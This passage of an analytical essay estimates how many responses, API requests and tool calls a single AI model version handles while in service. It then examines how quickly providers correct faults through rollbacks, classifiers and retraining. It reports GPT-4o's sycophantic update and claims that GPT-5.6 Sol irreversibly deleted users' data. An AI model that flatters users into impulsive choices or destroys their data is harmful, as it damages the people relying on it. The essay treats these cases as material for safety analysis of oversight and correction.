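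In India, by contrast, weekly Codex users rose 27-fold from the start of 2026, while daily interactions rose more than 20-fold by late April, according to The Indian Express' *India emerges as a key Codex market with 27x user growth*. The user figure may be about a month newer, but there is no sign that the average user was doing more. An "interaction" could also be a prompt that leads to any number of actions.

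The mix of work is also changing. More than a quarter of Codex requests from India are unrelated to coding, and OpenAI says the number of office workers using Codex, about a fifth of its users worldwide, is growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. The tool-call figures in the table come from coding and may not fit other work. Drafting a contract might take five calls, and searching a few hundred documents for one clause might take far more than 40.

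A company could count an agent with ten subagents as one agent or as eleven. If Anthropic's count of 30,000 includes only main agents, the 80-second interval is between actions by a main agent and its subagents combined, so each of them acts less often than that. This does not change the total of a billion decisions, but it matters when applying the same rate to another company's agents.

Retries can inflate a count of decisions. When a connection fails after the model has answered, the software may send the same request again, and the server produces two responses although the agent acts on only one. But when a command fails and the model reads the error message and tries again, the second attempt is a new decision and should count. A total of requests includes both kinds of retry.

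Chat and agent use may soon become harder to tell apart. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's* that OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes. A message in the merged product could lead to one reply or a hundred tool calls, but either way it would add only one to the message total.

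## One version's share of the traffic and its time in service

The totals so far cover all of a provider's models. The 15 billion tokens a minute that OpenAI's API reached in March 2026 include large and small models, both new and old, and several sets of weights share the estimated 4.3 billion daily messages to ChatGPT. Estimating the figure for one version requires the other two terms of the formula, traffic share and days in service. Providers publish almost nothing about traffic share, but they publish enough dates to measure time in service fairly well.

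### How providers divide their requests

By autumn 2026 OpenAI was selling its models in four tiers. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol $2, GPT-6.1 Terra $1 and GPT-6 Luna 10 cents, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one API. A business sorting a million emails has little reason to use Astra, which costs a hundred times as much as Luna. Many developers also keep using an older model because their software already works with it.

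Model names are a poor guide to how traffic divides among versions. OpenRouter lists 154 OpenAI models, but some entries are the same model with different settings. For example, "GPT-6 Astra Pro" has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but is set to reason for longer, so its answers belong in Astra's count.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are also one model under two names, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is open only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. When Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead. That model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to the Turkish technology site Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı*.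 A customer who requests only Fable 5.2 can therefore get answers from three sets of weights.

Access also depends on payment. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 to paying and education customers in ChatGPT's Work mode and in Codex, and to developers through the API, according to the Japanese site Mynavi News. Free ChatGPT users didn't get either model that day.

A provider can also let an automatic router choose the model for each request. ChatGPT's router used to send some questions from free users to a slower reasoning model. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Free Users to Cheaper Default AI Model* that OpenAI later stopped this for free users and for subscribers to Go, a low-cost plan, and gave them GPT-5.2 Instant by default. That decision shifted traffic between versions without a new release, so the shift can't be seen from release dates alone.

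### Public evidence on shares

The default version almost certainly has the largest share of ChatGPT's traffic, because most people never change the default. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization* describes GPT-5.5 Instant replacing GPT-5.3 Instant as the default for all users at once.

OpenAI doesn't publish the default model's share of messages, but the number of subscribers allows a rough estimate. A little over 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay. If each of them sends three times as many messages as a free user and uses another model for half of those messages, while free users stay with the default, the default answers 89% of all messages. The real share could be much lower if OpenAI sends free users to a smaller model once they reach a usage limit, or if a lot of use has moved to Work. A range of 50% to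 90% seems reasonable.

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4o, once the default model, accounted for only 0.1% of daily traffic shortly before OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026). Out of 2.5 billion messages a day, that is still 2.5 million responses.

The best public evidence for the API is OpenRouter's count of tokens for each model. The table covers the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models in early to mid-November 2026. It combines entries that use the same weights, and each share is a percentage of the total for these eight versions only.

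| Version | Date listed on OpenRouter | Tokens (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | 9.11 | 47% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | 4.53 | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 July 2026 | 3.05 | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | 1.27 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 September 2026 | 0.40 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 0.39 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September 2026 | 0.30 | 2% |
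| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 July 2026 | 0.19 | 1% |

GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, accounts for about 2% of the tokens. Luna accounts for 47%, and its share of requests is probably higher, since developers use it for short jobs such as classification.

Ranking by revenue would reverse the order of Astra and Luna. Astra costs a hundred times as much per token, so if the two handle a similar mix of input and output, developers spend more than four times as much on it.

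These shares may not hold for OpenAI's API as a whole. OpenRouter's customers are developers who pick models by name and can easily switch when a cheaper one appears. A large company that connects directly to OpenAI may behave quite differently. The sample is also small, because the 19 trillion tokens in the table are fewer than OpenAI's API processed in one day in March. OpenRouter doesn't state what period its count covers. The count probably covers recent use rather than all use since each model's release, because GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship from April to July, is listed with only 37 billion tokens.

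The developers' own advice suggests that their most capable models aren't the most used. According to Mediasat, Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks even though Fable 5.2 beats it on nearly every test the company ran. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as the model for everyday work and says many employees use it by default.

An estimate for one frontier version depends heavily on which version we mean. ChatGPT's default model may handle most of the messages in the largest chat service, while a flagship model may process a few percent of an API's tokens.

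### How long until a successor arrives

The next table gives the number of days from each version's release to its successor's in the same product line. The release dates of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 come from OpenAI's deprecation page, which lists models due for shutdown. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025). Most of the later OpenAI dates come from OpenRouter, whose listings can be a day off. For instance, it lists GPT-6 Astra on 4 September, but the rollout began on the 3rd.

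Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives each current Claude model an earliest possible retirement date, which seems to be exactly a year after release. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, and Anthropic promises to keep it until at least 9 November 2027. Anthropic promised to keep Opus 4.6 until at least 5 February 2027, so by the same rule it came out on 5 February 2026.

The Gemini dates come from Google's API changelog, except the date for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which became generally available on 12 November 2026 according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Hydrogen looks like the successor to the Flash line despite its new kind of name, because it is a fast, efficient model with free access.

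| Product line | Version | Released | Successor | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flagship | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 98 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 28 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.4 | 84 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 50 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 24 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 |
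| OpenAI Sol | GPT-6 Sol | 22 Sep 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 Sep 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 49 |
| ChatGPT default | GPT-5.2 Instant | 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 82 |
| | GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | about 63 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 111 |
| | Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| | Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| | Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 42 |
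| | Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | Opus 5 | 57 |
| | Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet | Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | Sonnet 4.6 | 141 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 17 Feb 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 133 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 30 Jun 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | 90 |
| Claude Fable | Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 84 |
| | Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 69 |
| Gemini Pro | 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 3.1 Pro Preview | 93 |
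| | 3.1 Pro Preview | 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 236 |
| Gemini Flash | 3 Flash Preview | 17 Dec 2025 | 3.5 Flash | 153 |
| | 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 3.6 Flash | 63 |
| | 3.6 Flash | 21 Jul 2026 | 3.7 Flash | 23 |
| | 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 3.8 Flash | 20 |
| | 3.8 Flash | 2 Sep 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 71 |

The median of the 29 intervals is 71 days. The intervals range from a week for GPT-6 Sol to almost eight months for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

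Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has a shorter figure of about seven weeks. That is the median time a model holds first place on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The figure doesn't measure how long a model is used, because a model loses first place as soon as a competitor scores higher, even if none of its customers leave. A model can also be its company's flagship without ever leading. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 at launch on a comparable index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5.2 at 65, according to Mynavi News. It would have spent no time in first place there, yet it presumably began answering requests that day.

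### When the traffic moves, and when the version is shut off

A version stays in service after its successor comes out, often for much longer than it was the newest. The dates below show how much its time as the newest version and its total time in service can differ.

| Version and service | Days until successor | Days until most traffic moved | Days until shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant, ChatGPT | 82 | probably little more than 82 | 183 |
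| GPT-5, OpenAI API | 98 | unknown | 491 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI API | 28 | unknown | 504 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic API | 111 | unknown | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic API | 141 | unknown | 427 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Google API | 93 | at most 111 | 111 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google API | 20 | at most 56 | 56 |

OpenAI moves most of ChatGPT's traffic to a new version when it changes the default model, because people who never choose a model get the new one. GPT-5.3 Instant stayed available to paying users for three months after such a change, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT’s default model again*. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 on 12 June 2026, existing conversations continued on the matching GPT-5.5 model, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), so a single conversation could span two versions.

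API customers usually decide when to switch models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. GPT-4o, however, is getting only three months, from October 2026 to January 2027. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service on Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a model may still be available there after Anthropic shuts it down.

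The OpenRouter counts roughly indicate how quickly developers switch. GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-5.6 Luna on 22 September at half the price per input token. In the November count, GPT-5.6 Luna still had a quarter of the two models' combined tokens. Customers of the more expensive Sol models seem to have moved faster, since GPT-5.6 Sol had only about 7% of the tokens across the three Sol versions. If the counting period began before late September, both figures include some use from before the successors existed, and developers switched faster than the figures suggest.

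Some customers skip versions. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, so a company that waits until GPT-5 shuts down in December 2026 may never send a request to GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 or 5.5. A superseded version can also gain traffic. On 1 October OpenAI recommended that GPT-5.1 users move to GPT-6 Sol, which already had a successor.

For an average version, "days in service" is roughly the number of days between releases, if each day is counted as a full day of the provider's traffic. Suppose a provider releases a new version every 60 days and its total traffic stays constant. In 600 days it releases ten versions, which share roughly 600 days of traffic, so each handles about 60 days' worth on average. This holds whether customers switch overnight or take three months, because slow switching reduces a version's traffic at first but extends its use after the next release,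 and the two effects cancel.

The interval between releases is therefore the right number of days to multiply by a product line's traffic. For GPT-5, using the time until shutdown would give 491 days instead of 98, five times too many, unless the traffic share were an average over all 491 days. The time until shutdown still matters because a fault in an old version can keep affecting customers long after the developer has released a better one.

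### Snapshots and floating names

OpenAI's "chat-latest" and Google's "gemini-flash-latest" are floating names, which point to whichever snapshot the provider currently chooses. A dated snapshot name, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", identifies one release of a model.

A floating name may not switch to a new model until well after its release. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came out on 18 November 2025, but Google didn't point "gemini-pro-latest" to it until 21 January 2026, 64 days later. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came out 29 days after that. An application that used the floating name would not have used Gemini 3 Pro for most of its time as the newest model.

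Developers don't always know which kind of name they are using. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer asks whether the short name "gpt-5-mini" will keep working after the dated snapshot behind it shuts down, and if so, which model it will point to. OpenAI now lists the same shutdown date for both names, so the short name will stop working too.

Google sometimes redirects requests for a specific model version to a newer one. Since 8 October 2026, it has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash, so an application that still requests "gemini-3.7-flash" receives answers from different weights. Requests to a retired Claude model fail. Even a date in the name has not always prevented a switch. In May 2025, developers complained that Google had silently redirected requests for a Gemini preview dated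 25 March to one dated 6 May.

Floating names receive little of OpenRouter's traffic. The four that track Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna together account for about 245 billion tokens, just over 1% of the total in the earlier table. Floating names matter much more in ChatGPT, where hundreds of millions of people use a default that is in effect a floating name, without seeing the name.

ChatGPT's default model changes more often than its public name does. GPT-5.5 Instant probably became the default on 5 May 2026, the day OpenRouter added an entry for ChatGPT's current Instant model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update on 28 May that made its answers easier to read and less prone to long lists, but the name stayed the same. The update applied to the API as well as to ChatGPT, so it probably changed the model's weights rather than the instructions ChatGPT gives it. The four chat-latest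 moves listed earlier came next. The third was on 7 October, the same day that GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT, according to MacRumors.

GPT-6 arrived 155 days after GPT-5.5 Instant debuted. During that time the default model apparently used four sets of weights, for an average of 39 days each. Counting only the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 would therefore overestimate the life of a version by a factor of four.

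Counting every known change since GPT-5.2 Instant gives seven completed intervals of 82, 63, 23, 27, 43, 62 and 48 days. The median is 48 days, which happens to be almost the same as Epoch's seven weeks. The median is more likely too long than too short, because a provider can change the weights behind a name without announcing it. OpenAI also changed GPT-4o under its existing name in April 2025 and reversed the update within days.

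## Estimates of decisions per version

ChatGPT's default model gave about 185 billion responses in autumn 2025 before its successor arrived. The same multiplication gives about 140 billion requests for a popular model on Google's API in late 2026, and about 20 billion tool calls for a model behind a leading coding agent. The ChatGPT figure is probably right within a factor of two or three. The API figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, mainly because Google doesn't publish each version's share of traffic or the average length of a request.

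### ChatGPT's default model in autumn 2025

GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest model for 98 days, from 7 August to 13 November 2025. At the rate of 2.5 billion messages a day that OpenAI reported in July, ChatGPT would have handled 245 billion messages in that time. If the default model answered 50% to 90% of them, it gave 123 billion to 221 billion responses.

The range should be somewhat wider. OpenAI counted over 800 million weekly users in October, up from 700 million in July, which means 2.9 billion messages a day if each user sent as many as before. OpenAI may also have changed the weights during those 98 days without changing the model's name. It has done so several times since, and the median interval between known changes to the default model is 48 days.

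| Input | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 2.5 billion | 2.7 billion | 2.9 billion | 1.2 |
| Share answered by the default | 50% | 70% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Days in service | 48 | 98 | 98 | 2.0 |
| Responses per version | 60 billion | 185 billion | 256 billion | 4.3 |

The number of days accounts for slightly more of the spread than the share does, so a complete log of weight changes would improve this estimate more than a new message count would.

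The table leaves out requests that the same weights answered through the API, but these would make little difference. OpenAI's API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, and a fifth of that traffic over 98 days, at 5,000 tokens a request, comes to 34 billion requests.

### A model on Google's API in late 2026

Google's API was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by late October 2026, as Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports from Alphabet's quarterly results. That is 46 trillion tokens a day. Suppose one version handles a fifth of them for 75 days, and its average request uses 5,000 tokens:

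46 trillion × 20% × 75 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 138 billion requests

The share and the request length are assumptions. The low and high shares in the next table are those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna on OpenRouter, and Google's customers may divide their use differently. For days in service, the table uses the 29 release intervals from the previous section, excluding the three shortest and three longest.

| Input | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low |
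|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens a minute | 27 billion | 32 billion | 37 billion | 1.4 |
| Share of tokens | 2% | 20% | 47% | 24 |
| Days in service | 28 | 75 | 133 | 4.8 |
| Tokens per request | 20,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Requests per version | 1.1 billion | 138 billion | 3.3 trillion | 3,100 |

(The low figure for tokens a minute is the average for a version that served from July to October. The high one is the average for a version that started in mid-October, if traffic keeps growing by 40% a quarter.)

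Total traffic is the only input Google publishes, and it hardly affects the spread. The share and the request length each change the result by a factor of 20 or more.

### A leading coding agent

The earlier estimates for Codex and Claude Code suggest that a leading coding agent makes between 100 million and 1 billion tool calls a day, with 600 million as the middle estimate. Several model versions handle those calls. OpenAI doesn't publish each version's share of Codex calls, so the values below are guesses.

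| Input | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls a day | 100 million | 600 million | 1 billion | 10 |
| Share made by one version | 20% | 50% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Days in service | 28 | 75 | 133 | 4.8 |
| Tool calls per version | 0.6 billion | 22.5 billion | 120 billion | 210 |

Here the daily total causes most of the spread, because OpenAI publishes users rather than actions.

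The estimate is much smaller for a less popular agent. Google's Antigravity, a platform for building software with agents, had more than 2.4 million weekly users in July 2026, according to Pichai. The middle estimate for Codex is equivalent to 40 calls a day per weekly user. At that rate, Antigravity's users would generate 96 million calls a day, and a version that made half of them for 75 days would make 3.6 billion calls.

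### Why powers of ten suit these numbers

Each estimate is calculated by multiplying and dividing its inputs, so an error in any input changes the result by the same factor. If the true request length is 20,000 tokens instead of 5,000, the true number of requests is a quarter of the estimate, whatever the other inputs are. It is therefore more natural to state the uncertainty as "within a factor of ten" than as "plus or minus 100 billion", which could make the lower bound negative.

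Ordinary averages also work badly for these estimates. The API model's low and high results are 1.1 billion and 3.3 trillion, and their average is about 1.7 trillion, which is half the high result but 1,500 times the low one. Their geometric mean is 60 billion, which differs by a factor of about 55 from both results.

A power of ten is written as 10 with an exponent, so 10⁹ is a billion and 10¹² is a trillion. Multiplying two such numbers means adding their exponents. This turns a product of uncertain factors into a sum, which makes it easy to compare the factors. For the API model, moving each input from its central to its low value lowers the exponent of the result by these amounts:

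- share of tokens, from 20% to 2%: 1.00
- tokens per request, from 5,000 to 20,000: 0.60
- days in service, from 75 to 28: 0.43
- tokens a minute, from 32 to 27 billion: 0.07

Together they lower the exponent by 2.1, which divides the central estimate by about 127. But all four inputs are unlikely to be at their lowest at once. If the errors are independent, the standard rule is to square the four amounts, add the squares and take the square root. This gives 1.25, so the combined low estimate is 8 billion requests, or the central estimate divided by about 18. The next table applies the rule in both directions to all three cases.

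| Case | Combined low | Central | Combined high |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT default, responses | 84 billion | 185 billion | 240 billion |
| API model, requests | 8 billion | 138 billion | 940 billion |
| Coding agent, tool calls | 2.4 billion | 22.5 billion | 59 billion |

Rounded to powers of ten, the ChatGPT default gave about 10¹¹ responses, the API model answers 10¹⁰ to 10¹² requests, and the coding agent's model makes about 10¹⁰ tool calls. More digits would mislead, since the figure of 138 billion assumes that an average request uses 5,000 tokens, and assuming 4,000 or 6,000 instead would change its second digit.

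The rule for independent errors makes the API range too narrow, because models with a larger share of tokens tend to get shorter requests. Developers give small, cheap models huge numbers of short jobs and save the expensive flagship for long ones. A small model with 47% of Google's tokens and 1,000 tokens a request would answer 1.6 trillion requests in 75 days, while a flagship with 2% of the tokens and 20,000 tokens a request would answer about 3.5 billion.

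For a model like GPT-6 Astra, a few billion API requests is therefore a better guess than 138 billion. A flagship's total also includes use in the developer's own products, but price limits that too. According to Rijo, only paying subscribers can choose Gemini 4 Argon, Google's frontier model released in October 2026, in the Gemini app, and free accounts have had only the small Flash-Lite model since 9 October.

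### The same work in different units

The coding agent's 22.5 billion tool calls could amount to forty times fewer decisions or twenty thousand times more, depending on what counts as one decision. The table uses the earlier figures of 10 tool calls per prompt, 40 calls per task, 320 tokens written per call and 20,000 tokens processed per call. It also assumes that the agent ends each prompt with one text response to the user.

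| Unit | Count for one version |
|---|---|
| Tokens read and written | 450 trillion |
| Tokens written | 7.2 trillion |
| Responses | 25 billion |
| Tool calls | 22.5 billion |
| User prompts | 2.25 billion |
| Tasks | 560 million |

The token total is 800,000 times the number of tasks. The numbers of responses and tool calls are nearly equal, so for this agent it hardly matters which we count.

The difference between counting requests and counting judgements matters more when one response contains many judgements, as with OpenAI's Decisions API. In October 2026 OpenAI raised the limit on this API from 200 to 400 questions per request, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A business that had been sending full batches could then get the same judgements with half as many requests. If even 1% of the API model's 138 billion requests carried 400 questions each, those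 requests would contain about 550 billion judgements, about four times the total number of requests.

### What research on energy use implies

Research on AI energy use offers some comparable numbers because it examines how much work a model does over its life. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) defines a model's lifetime energy as the energy used for training plus the energy used for inference (running the trained model to answer requests) over its time in service. The paper defines the crossover point as the moment when total inference energy equals training energy.

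*Power Hungry Processing* (2023) gives the same comparison in numbers of answers for four models from BLOOMz, a family of openly available language models. The one that used the most energy in training took 51,686 kilowatt-hours. If each answer used a tenth of a watt-hour, an assumption made here for illustration, this model's answers would have used as much energy as its training after about 517 million answers. The paper notes that such a number may seem large for a single copy of a model but is reached quickly when many copies run in parallel. ChatGPT's default model in autumn 2025 gave that many responses in about seven hours.

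The crossover is only a lower bound on the lifetime count of a popular model. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of this research, cites a finding that inference accounts for most of the computing done by widely used models. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* gives an estimate that inference accounts for 80% to 90% of all AI computing. This estimate allows a rough check on the API model, using computing instead of energy.

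Training a standard language model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token of training text (a parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights). Running the model takes about 2 per parameter for each token, because it skips the step that works out how to adjust the weights. One token of training therefore costs as much as three tokens of inference, which gives:

inference tokens = 3 × training tokens × (inference computing ÷ training computing)

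If inference takes 80% of the computing and training takes the other 20%, the ratio in brackets is 4. If inference takes 90%, the ratio is 9. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens, an assumed but plausible number, would then process 240 to 540 trillion tokens while in service. At 5,000 tokens a request, that is 48 to 108 billion requests, compared with the 138 billion calculated from Google's traffic.

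The agreement is encouraging, but it depends partly on the choice of 20 trillion. The industry-wide percentage also may not fit a single model. Some of the computing not used for inference presumably goes to experiments and abandoned models, so a successful model's ratio could be well above 9. Caching also lets a provider process repeated input with much less computing. A higher ratio and caching would both raise the number of requests.

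Under the same assumptions, the API model reaches its crossover after 60 trillion tokens. At a fifth of Google's API traffic, that takes six and a half days.

Average request length is as much of a problem in research on AI energy use as it is in this estimate. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) models the whole distribution of token lengths, because long requests use more energy and a single average can hide them. If a provider published even a rough distribution of request lengths, that would remove one of the two largest uncertainties in the API estimate.

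### Growing traffic and shorter intervals

Growing traffic raises the number of decisions per version, but providers are also replacing their models sooner, which lowers it. By Rijo's figures, Google's API traffic grew about 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. To keep the tokens per version constant, Google would have had to cut the time between releases to less than a quarter of what it was.

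Its Flash models came fairly close to this balance. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was the newest Flash model for 153 days, when the API averaged about 15 billion tokens a minute. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the newest for 71 days, when the average was about 32 billion. The API processed about 3.3 quadrillion tokens in each period, so the two versions did similar amounts of work if they handled similar shares of those tokens. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the newest for only 20 days, during which the API processed less than a quarter as much.

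The number of messages per ChatGPT version may have risen or fallen, depending on whether OpenAI changed GPT-5's weights during its 98 days. If the weights stayed the same, that version received 245 billion messages, at 2.5 billion a day. With the estimated 4.3 billion messages a day in autumn 2026 and 48 days between weight changes, a version receives 206 billion, which is slightly fewer. But if OpenAI was already changing the weights every 48 days in 2025, each version then received only 120 billion, and the number has risen by 70%.

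Anthropic's growth has probably raised the number of decisions per version more than its faster releases have lowered it. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, the company's revenue was 14 times higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and most of it comes from customers who pay by usage. If prices stayed the same and Anthropic halved the time between versions, each version would still process about seven times as many tokens as before. The number of requests may have grown less, since agents use more tokens per request.

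New versions may also be gaining traffic sooner after release. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that developers' use of Gemini 4 Argon grew three and a half times faster in its first week than their use of Gemini 3 had. Faster switching moves more of a version's decisions into the weeks just after release, when the company that built it has had the least time to find faults, though the average number of decisions per version stays the same.

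Google is also releasing models faster. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon 15 days after releasing Argon, but at first only trusted cyber defenders could use Carbon, so most of Argon's customers couldn't switch. Gemini 4 Neon has since outperformed Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task, according to HeadTopics' *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に* (2026).

Agents that run all the time could more than make up for the shorter intervals, especially for flagships. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that keep working after the user's first instruction and can hand work to subagents. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that they run on GPT-6 Astra. If a million Dots each made one tool call every 80 seconds, the slower of the rates estimated for Anthropic's internal agents, they would make about 1.1 billion tool calls a day, or 81 billion in 75 days.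 That is more than twenty times the 3.5 billion requests estimated for a flagship on Google's API.

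## Corrections that arrive before a new version does

The estimates of 10¹⁰ to 10¹² decisions per version matter for safety only if a fault lasts as long as the version does. Often it doesn't. A provider can put the old weights back, change the instructions that accompany every request, add a classifier, send requests to a different model or suspend an account, all within hours or days. For faults that disappear this way, days in service is the wrong number to multiply by. The right one is the correction time, which runs from the first occurrence of a fault to the moment the deployed system no longer shows it:

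faulty decisions ≤ requests per day × share of requests affected × correction time in days

A quick remedy has to reach the place where the fault is, though, and someone has to notice the fault first.

### What each remedy can reach

| Remedy | What the provider changes | Faults it can stop | Faults it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Serves an earlier set of weights again | Those that the latest update introduced | Those that the earlier weights share |
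| System prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions it adds to each request | Habits the model can suppress when told to | Those in API traffic, where customers write the instructions |
| Classifier | Adds a program that blocks certain requests or answers | Behaviour that someone has already described | The same tendency in a form the classifier doesn't recognise |
| Rerouting | Has another model answer some requests | Those confined to one model | Those that both models share |
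| Suspension | Cuts off one customer | Misuse by that customer | Anything the model does to everyone |
| Retraining | Adjusts the weights | In principle, any fault that appears in the data and that the training objective penalises | Those that the data misses or the objective rewards |

Product settings can change just as fast. A day after launching ChatGPT Work in July 2026, OpenAI was already adjusting defaults that pushed users towards needlessly expensive settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*. The same article mentions two reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had irreversibly deleted users' data.

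The difference between a classifier and retraining matters most for the low-stakes argument. Suppose a model praises a user's decision to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and the provider adds a classifier that same day to block such answers. But the model still tends to agree with whatever the user has decided, so it keeps congratulating people who plan to lend their savings to a stranger. Retraining that weakened this tendency would help in both cases, and in others nobody had thought of.

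Christiano's argument assumes retraining, and the regret bound depends on an algorithm that learns from all past cases. A growing list of filters has no such guarantee, because people have to notice and block each new form of a fault separately. Counting the filters and prompts as part of the system that learns would make the latency k much smaller, but it would also make the engineers who write them part of the learning algorithm, and the theory has no bound on their performance.

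This hardly matters for a fault that always takes the same form. A good filter prevents the damage as well as retraining would, so correction time is the right measure. For a general tendency, the time until retraining takes effect is closer to latency in the theory's sense.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A correction has four stages: noticing the fault, diagnosing it, making a fix and rolling the fix out. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter its users. The update also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI published enough dates to time most stages of the correction.

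OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Everyone had it by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

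OpenAI took two to three days to notice the problem, made the first fix within hours, and took another day to complete the rollback. Diagnosis took almost no time, because a company only has to know that an update is to blame to roll it back. OpenAI was still working out the underlying cause when it published its account on 2 May.

At its daily totals for December 2024 and July 2025, ChatGPT would have received between 4 and 10 billion messages in the four days from Friday to Tuesday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users at the time. Scaling either daily total to that many users gives 1.7 to 1.8 billion messages a day, or about 7 billion in four days. The number of flattering replies must have been much lower, because other models answered some of the messages, many questions left little room for flattery, and the new system prompt was in place for about the last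 two days.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. If the flattery had lasted until the next regular update, ChatGPT would have handled about 120 billion messages in the meantime, roughly seventeen times as many as it handled before the correction.

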